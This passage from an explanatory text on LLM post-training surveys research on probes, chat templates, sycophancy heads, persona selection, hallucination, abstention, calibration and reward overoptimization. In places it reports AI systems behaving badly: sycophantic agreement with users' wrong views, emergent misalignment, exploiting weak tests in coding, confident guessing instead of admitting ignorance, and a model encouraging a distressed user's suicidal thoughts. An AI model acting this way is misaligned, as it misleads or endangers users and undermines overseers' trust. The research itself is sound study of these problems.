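| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved four of the six models. The two Gemma base models rarely used the words "True" and "False", so their base scores are less reliable. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe fitted on statements without "not" ranked statements with "not" in the wrong order. These base models apparently had a strong signal for whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of negation. After fine-tuning on example answers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

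The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. OLMo 2's example answers included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. To test whether such data matters, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labeled news texts.

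| Texts | Conversations only | With labeled news |
|---|---|---|
| newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The model learned from the labels to use signs of AI authorship that work for news but lead to wrong answers on chat messages. A probe fitted on news in the base model, before any fine-tuning, made similar mistakes on the chat messages, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. Probes on the texts themselves worked about as well after this training as before, so a small amount of data had changed how the model used information it already had. The experiment doesn't explain why OLMo 2's official fine-tuning worsened its judgments of news and textbooks, since the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that drop.

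Swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus showed where fine-tuning had changed the model. Halfway through the layers, replacing the base model's states for a textbook summary with the fine-tuned model's left the base model's $d'$ at 0.43. Replacing the states after the summary, where the prompt asks the question, lowered it to −0.42. By this depth, the two versions had nearly interchangeable states for the summary but differed in how they used it.

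The change also seems to involve the early layers, not only the last ones. When Laubrock put the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus under the base model's other 24, $d'$ fell from 0.43 to −0.50. This is lower than the fine-tuned model's own −0.04, so combining the two models itself had some effect.

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed the model's internal states for the negated statements. Copying only these states into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, and the base model's upper layers could use them without further training. It made no difference whether the statement came before or after the question, so the model must have learned a better way to encode "not". Post-training therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents negation, whereas for the authorship question it mostly left the representations alone and changed how the model uses them.

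### The tokens between the request and the answer

In an ordinary chat, the chat template puts marker tokens between the user's last word and the answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used crosscoders to compare base and chat models. According to *Represented but misread*, their results suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is at these tokens. This is plausible because the model has by then read the whole request but has not started to answer. Laubrock's prompts had no template, yet the difference between the two versions still appeared mostly after the text, so the position may matter more than the special symbols.

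A developer can test the template's effect by leaving it out. Maczan (2026) did this in *As a Language Model* with eight tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters, and also tested their base versions. Maczan asked the models about themselves, for example what happens computationally as they write. A language model then counted two kinds of reply: disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", and claims of experience, such as "I feel".

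| | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The new weights raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 17. Without the template, the tuned models produced claims of experience more often than their base versions did. For example, when the prompt was a question about what it feels like to be itself, the tuned Gemma 2 9B's answer included "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without the template, but was a denial of having feelings with it. A model's statements about its inner life depend partly on a few formatting tokens, so these statements are poor evidence about whether it has one.

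Maczan then looked for the disclaimers in the internal states of three models, subtracting each model's average state when it was not disclaiming from its average state when it was. Adding twice the resulting direction at a middle layer, a technique called *steering*, raised the rate of disclaimers without the template from 28% to 50% in Qwen, 33% to 53% in Llama and 52% to 75% in Gemma. Each result matched or exceeded the model's normal rate with the template. A random direction of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 percentage points, so the result for Qwen is harder to interpret.

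### Components that carry the user's opinion

Post-training can also change how strongly a remark in the prompt affects the answer. In some of the authorship tests, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Someone who treats this as a prior probability would shift the log-odds of every answer by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.77.$$

The base models shifted theirs by 6% to 51% of this amount. Five of the six tuned models shifted theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times the amount. Tuned models had more extreme log-odds in general, which explains part of the difference. Laubrock also speculates that the tuned models treat the sentence as a hint about the expected answer.

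Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced what happens when a user states a wrong opinion. They used multiple-choice science questions that a tuned model answered correctly unless the user said they believed one of the wrong options. They examined *attention heads*, components within each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 of them.

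Information about the user's opinion reached the last token position at around layer 12, and the model selected its answer from layer 17 onwards. A few early attention heads carried this information. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the four most important heads with their outputs from a run without the opinion, the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. The same heads were usually involved when the user described the wrong option without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

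The base model already had most of this machinery. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest heads for selecting an answer. Fine-tuning evidently strengthened the existing opinion mechanism but barely changed the one for selecting an answer. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a head's output fully restores the original answer. The answer heads had almost identical effects in both versions, 0.117 and 0.118.

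The doubling probably overstates the change. The researchers picked the heads with the largest effects in the tuned model, which favors heads that happen to be stronger there. Across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model rose only 1.33 times as fast as in the base model. The researchers also gave the tuned model its chat template but gave the base model plain text, so some of the increase may come from the template. They compared only one pair of models.

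### The Assistant as a character

In these experiments, post-training repeatedly strengthens or redirects something the base model already had. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic propose a more general version of this idea. During next-token training, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting what someone will write next requires some idea of who is writing. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users of an AI assistant are in effect talking to a character whose words the model generates.

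The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* recommends two earlier versions of the idea, *Simulators* by the pseudonymous writer Janus and *the void* by the blogger nostalgebraist. Janus distinguishes the model from the characters it simulates, and nostalgebraist argues that developers left the Assistant strangely undefined when they first asked models to play it. Askell and colleagues had already applied a version of the idea in 2021 with their 14 fictional conversations.

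The proposal resembles the earlier sum over kinds of document, with characters in place of documents. Post-training can raise the probability of an Assistant-like character, which is selection, or change how that character replies, which is refinement. Selection has a testable consequence. Suppose a model gives a careful expert a probability of 0.9 and a saboteur 0.1, and we train it on an answer with a hidden flaw. If the expert would write such an answer 1% of the time and the saboteur 20% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the saboteur's probability to

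$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.69.$$

The model should then behave worse on unrelated requests too, because a saboteur gives bad advice about more than one subject. Researchers have observed this spread and call it *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) used a feature dictionary to compare internal states before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned characters, and one for a toxic character controlled the behavior most. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment.

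The proposal might also explain some odd mistakes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, mentions that Claude once promised to bring Anthropic staff their snacks itself and described the blazer and tie it would have on. Nobody would have trained it to say this, but most characters in its training text have bodies and clothes.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to find the Assistant among a model's other characters. They asked tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a ghost or a hive. For each role, they combined 5 instructions with 240 questions and averaged the internal states over the replies that stayed in character. They did the same for the models' default behavior.

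They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from fantastical or dramatic roles, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as a reviewer or a consultant. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of this direction, but at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine. The researchers define the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the average default state and the average role-playing state. This axis points in nearly the same direction as the first one found by the analysis.

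The base version of Gemma had almost identical main directions. This alone is not strong evidence that the base model already contained the Assistant, because the researchers gave it the tuned model's replies to read, and any model that can distinguish a ghost's lines from a consultant's might produce similar directions. Steering base models as they write is a better test. Pushing them along the axis made helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches, more likely and spiritual ones less likely. The Assistant therefore seems to build on human characters from the original training text.

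Post-training also only loosely keeps the model in this role. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models near the Assistant end, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own nature often moved them away. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by limiting how far the internal states could move along the axis.

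Other evidence for persona selection is less specific. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well in base models as in tuned ones, and counts this as support for persona selection. The result is also consistent with almost any other theory in which models learn about emotions from human writing.

### Training a character on purpose

If post-training selects and refines a character, developers should be able to choose which one, a practice they call *character training*. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, large developers do this routinely, but as of mid-2026 there was little public research on it.

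In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for training a model to take on a character. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one. A larger model answered requests in character, and DPO trained three small tuned models to prefer the larger model's answers to their own. Each small model then wrote 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

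The researchers repeatedly told a model to pick one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had another model guess the choice from the reply. After training, the models chose the intended traits more often and their opposites less often. They also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87. However, all three models had imitated the same teacher, which also judged the replies, so the convergence may reflect that teacher's influence.

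Developers could also start shaping the assistant's character during pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that inserts a planned character's moral reflections into ordinary training documents. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to a character the model has already learned.

### Traits learned from stories about people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another and no AI appears. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice.

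The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude and in none with users who stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In another experiment, with Kimi-K2.6 as the assistant, the helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator hinted through their body language that they were reluctant. After training on these stories, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

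The assistant adopted more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters another, it mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. If a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The researchers call this the *affinity effect* and used it to find out what kind of person the assistant resembles. The assistant adopted more habits and moral beliefs from characters who had attended universities such as Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters who had attended less prestigious ones.

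According to the paper, these results may conflict with the persona selection model. If the Assistant were one distinct character, a story about a human named Alex shouldn't change it. The conflict disappears if characters share traits inside the model, so that learning something about one helpful person changes the model's predictions about helpful people in general. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because if the Assistant can pick up traits from any character it resembles, we need an independent measure of resemblance to predict which traits it will pick up. The Assistant Axis might provide that measure.

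### What else reinforcement learning might build

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona selection model explains. On one reading, the network only predicts what the Assistant would do and has no aims of its own. On a rival reading, the Assistant is a mask over a system that has acquired other goals. The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that which reading is right affects what any alignment technique achieves, since improving the character may leave the rest of the system unchanged. A less dramatic possibility is that reinforcement learning builds habits and skills that don't belong to any character, such as exploiting weak tests in coding tasks.

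The mathematics of RLHF gives the rival readings some support. The reward depends on the answer, so a program that passes its tests gets the same score whatever kind of character would have written it. Only the KL penalty and the starting point tie the model to plausible human characters, and a small $\beta$ or a very long training run could weaken this tie. The persona selection model should therefore describe lightly trained assistants better than models that have had months of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Most of the experiments above used small or medium-sized open models, so they provide little evidence about the case where the theory is most likely to fail.

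Selection alone does not explain some findings well. When OLMo 2 learned to encode "not" correctly, it became better at reading, which is hard to describe as a change of character. Stronger opinion heads are more ambiguous, since either an agreeable character or a habit that training reinforced for earning approval would give the user's views more weight.

Changing the character is probably the most direct test. Researchers could train a model by reinforcement learning until it reliably exploits weak tests, then steer it away from the Assistant or have it play someone else. A tendency that belongs to the character should depend on which one the model is playing. If the model still exploits weak tests both as a scrupulous accountant and as a medieval monk, the training has built something more general. In the story experiments, habits did depend on the character, but the models had learned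 them by imitation, not by reinforcement learning.

Side effects would also help show whether fine-tuning selects a persona or adds a separate habit. If it selects a persona, rewarding a behavior should also strengthen other traits of people who behave that way in human writing. A model rewarded for cheating on tests, for example, might become more willing to lie about unrelated things. If fine-tuning adds only a separate habit, the cheating should spread to similar tasks without changing the model's honesty elsewhere.

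Comparing internal states before and after reinforcement learning could show whether features appear that are absent from the base model and affect behavior in every role. OLMo 3 7B would be a good subject, because Ai2 released a version that went straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, without example answers showing how an assistant behaves. If an Assistant-like character still appeared in that version, and moving the model away from that character removed the newly trained behavior, the persona selection model would have passed a much harder test than any so far.

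## Facts, confidence and admitting ignorance

To answer factual questions well, an assistant has to give the true answer rather than a common mistake, and admit when it doesn't know. Next-token training doesn't directly teach either skill. It rewards a model for repeating a myth as often as its training text does, and that text contains few admissions of ignorance because people rarely publish a page just to say they don't know something.

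Fine-tuning can help a model choose the truth over a myth if it has read both. But if the model has never read a person's birthday, the best it can do is abstain. Some researchers call both repeating a myth and making up a birthday *hallucinations*, while others use the word more narrowly, so two hallucination rates may measure different things.

### InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness

For requests that came with a source text, such as summarizing, OpenAI's labelers checked whether the models' answers included information that wasn't in the source. Ouyang and colleagues report made-up content in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Since the request contained everything the model needed, these figures measure how well each model kept to a source, not how well it remembered facts.

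TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, comes closer to measuring the second skill. Human judges rated whether each answer was informative as well as truthful, since a model could avoid every falsehood by always answering "I have no comment". The InstructGPT paper says in its summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in its detailed results it calls the improvement "small but significant". Both can be right only if GPT-3's rate was low. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

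TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which favors any model compared with GPT-3. On the other questions, InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so instead of confidently stating a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. But InstructGPT still accepted false premises, a fault related to agreeing with a user's false beliefs. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, some credited to "experts", before mentioning that there was no hard evidence. The researchers suspect that too few of their training prompts contained a false premise.

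### How correct examples can teach a model to invent

Training on example answers may encourage fabrication, even when every example is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and first author of the PPO paper, argued this in a 2023 talk that the technology news site The Decoder summarized.

In Schulman's picture, the network holds a store of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use them. Suppose an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the labeler answers "sci-fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to state facts it has stored. Now suppose the example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the title, *Solo*, was not in the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of a definite title, so the model learns to answer without having the fact.

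Even a careful labeler can't prevent this, because the labeler doesn't know what the model knows. Conversely, if a labeler writes "I don't know" about something the model has read, the model may learn to withhold facts.

The argument applies equally to examples written by a larger model. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make things up more often. If he was right, the problem should matter more now that developers rely mainly on synthetic answers.

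### A test with known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how unfamiliar facts affect PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from database entries, and first worked out which answers the model knew.

For each question, the researchers wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classified a fact as *unknown* if none of the 170 answers was correct (36% of facts), *highly known* if the most likely answer was correct with all ten prompts (24%), and *maybe known* if the most likely answer was correct with only some prompts (23%).

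They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of different kinds of facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and when it continued for 50 epochs.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
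|---|---|---|---|---|
| highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the highly known questions right, although it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning. The damage to accuracy came late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed training sets, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones by the best stopping point. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference.

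A simple formula described most of the results. Let $k$ be the known facts that the model has learned as a share of the training set, and $u$ the same for unknown facts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

which accounted for 86% of the variation. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The same pattern, with smaller effects, appeared on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded an organization. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis in what it knew.

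### Inventing answers or forgetting facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

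To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. This suggests that the damage didn't come from a habit of asserting things without knowing them, because both kinds of name should have encouraged that habit.

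In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the researchers also replaced one or two tokens of each realistic name with code-like tokens. The loss rose steadily as the new names became more similar to real cities in the base model's internal states, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures and 10.3 for the realistic names.

The explanation is that the network stores similar facts in overlapping weights. If $h$ is the internal state for a place name, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

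$$h_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot h_{\text{Milan}}.$$

This product is large when the two states are similar and small when one of the names is a code.

These experiments are good evidence about why models lose facts, but they don't settle Schulman's argument. They used questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, while Schulman was also concerned with questions it had never been able to answer. A model might keep every fact it had and still make up answers to those other questions. The experiment with invented places also used only one kind of fact. Overlap between similar names doesn't easily explain why learning locations affected answers about founders.

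Kang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang's team found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its reply resembles the replies to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those replies were definite, the model's reply will be definite too.

Forgetting and inventing have different remedies. To reduce forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's predictions as it learned new facts. This method, which is much like the KL penalty in RLHF, cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 and hardly reduced the learning of new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the quality of the answers.

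A developer can reduce made-up answers by changing what the training examples demonstrate. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model already knew half the answers, and replaced the other half with "I don't know". The table shows how this changed the replies to the test questions. Its figures are calculated from the share of questions each model answered and its accuracy on those.

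| Answers to the unknown half of the training set | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model's share of right answers was 6.7 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 34.6 points lower. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, the same as before.

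### When a guess is worth making

Which of the two models is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is above 0 only if $p > c/(1+c)$. The table shows the expected score of guessing.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
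|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing is always better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, a guess is worth making only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The two models from Gekhman's experiment score 43.0 and 36.3 out of 100 without a penalty, so the one that never abstains looks better. With a penalty of 1, they score −14.0 and 13.9. The abstaining model is ahead at any penalty above about 0.19.

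A developer can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing scores −0.40 on average on questions where the model's guesses are right 30% of the time. Abstaining scores 0, so training makes "I don't know" more likely on those questions. It makes answering more likely on questions where the guesses are right 80% of the time. Because the reward depends on the model's own successes and failures, nobody has to work out in advance what the model knows.

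Schulman proposed using example answers to show the model how to express uncertainty or question a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The examples are necessary because a model that never produces "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. The model also needs some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Schulman said models seem to have one, at least for simple questions.

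*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of training with verifiable rewards. Changing the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe drop in performance, especially in larger models. An overly generous reward would probably do harm. If a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.9 and a wrong answer earned 0, the model would do best to abstain whenever it was less than 90% sure.

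The same effect is harder to get from human comparisons. Schulman pointed out that a choice between two answers is a poor measure of how much more correct or informative one of them is. Long answers can mix true and false statements, just as 100 lines of code can contain one error. Labelers may also lack the information to check a claim, and then they judge it by how convincing it sounds. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. But comparisons can also encourage hedging, as InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin suggests.

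Some methods leave the weights alone. *I-CALM* (2026), for example, tries to make a model abstain according to its confidence without any further training.

### Calibration

To decide when to abstain, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Its estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability the model gives to its chosen letter as the estimate.

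Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with two options each. On half of them it gives its choice a probability of 90%, and it gets 45 of those 50 right. On the rest it gives its choice 60% and gets 30 of 50 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose fine-tuning triples the log-odds of every choice. The choices stay the same, so the model still gets 75 questions right, but its probabilities rise to 99.9% and 77%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 0 to 13.5 percentage points.

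OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy, before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the finished model was noticeably less so. Its average exam score barely changed, so the training made its probabilities less informative without making its answers worse.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model is systematically overconfident or underconfident, its next-token loss could be lowered by multiplying all its higher probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the total to 1. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, so it should remove such a simple error.

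Reinforcement learning has no comparable pressure. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a model that picks A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4 earns

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

on average. A model that always picks A earns 0.60. The higher reward therefore goes to the model that gives A a probability of 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

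The KL penalty limits this effect, but perhaps not by much. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of A over B by $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.02} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. After such training, the probability that the model gives an answer is a poor guide to how likely that answer is to be right.

If training has exaggerated all the model's preferences by about the same factor, a developer can repair its calibration by dividing every log-odds by a single number. This is *temperature scaling*, and it needs only a set of questions with known answers to find the right divisor. In the example with 100 questions, dividing by 3 would restore calibration exactly. If training has made the model sure of some things it used to doubt and left the rest alone, no single divisor can correct both groups.

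Another approach is to have the model state its confidence $q$ as a number and include that number in the reward. With the *Brier score*, the model loses $(1-q)^2$ if its answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if it says 60%, and 0.40 if it says 100%. This rewards honest confidence directly, but the model still has to learn which of its answers are doubtful.

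A well-calibrated model can still produce made-up facts. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it can give each of the 365 dates a probability of 0.27% and be perfectly calibrated. But a date sampled from those probabilities will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, turned this observation into a theorem about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many others are missing. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Patterns that recur often, such as the rules of grammar, don't cause the same problem, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*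 (2026), the *Nature* version of the later paper.

This result doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can decline to answer those.

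### Tests that reward guessing

If models can abstain, post-training could teach them to do it more often. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such guessing persists largely because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

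Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with made-up content. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. The researchers therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding it.

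They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula, guessing then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the scoring rule. If the question states it, one model can do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Researchers can test whether a model does this by comparing its error rates across thresholds, without looking at its internal probabilities.

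The argument shows that developers have a reason to favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing that reason causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises this point and presents its experiments as a complement to the theory. A model may invent a citation because it can't retrieve the real one, or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. The newer study compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally bad at retrieving an answer in both, but the honest reply differs, so the comparison helps separate inability from incentive.

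Benchmark scores aren't normally part of training, so they influence a model indirectly, through its developers' choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, developers usually use the same scoring rule to update the weights directly. Whether RLHF trains a model to admit ignorance depends on whether labelers prefer an honest "I don't know" to a plausible guess they can't check.

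Some researchers have changed how they report results. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats abstention as a decision to measure, and considers a model's error rate before counting fewer answers as a failure. Reported this way, the abstaining model in Gekhman's experiment answered 58.7% of the questions and got 38.2% of those wrong, while the other model answered all of them and got 57.0% wrong.

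Strong models still seem to guess a great deal, judging by figures from 2026. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score on the test at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. This rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 38% of all the questions and abstained on only about 5%.

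The figures don't support the website's conclusion that the highest-scoring models are those most prone to bluffing, rather than those with the most knowledge. A model can have more knowledge than its rivals and also guess whenever it lacks the answer. But the figures do show how much the scoring rule leaves out, since GPT-5.5's score would fall from 57 to about 19 if each wrong answer lost 1 point.

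## When people approve of answers that do not help them

RLHF trains a model to write answers that people approve of when they read them. Approval is evidence that an answer helps, but people can approve of answers that don't. A student may like a clear explanation of a proof and then fail the exam because the explanation was wrong.

An answer's usefulness, the rating a person gives it and the score a reward model gives it can all differ. Training directly raises only the score. If the reward model predicts people's ratings badly, the score can rise while the ratings fall, and collecting more human comparisons of answers can help correct this. Ratings can also rise while usefulness falls if people misjudge the answers. In that case, more comparisons from the same people will only make the reward model reproduce their mistakes more accurately.

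### When the score rises and quality falls

Pushing a model too far towards a high score can make its answers worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found with their Reddit summaries. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracing the whole curve would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized an assistant against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score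 changed.

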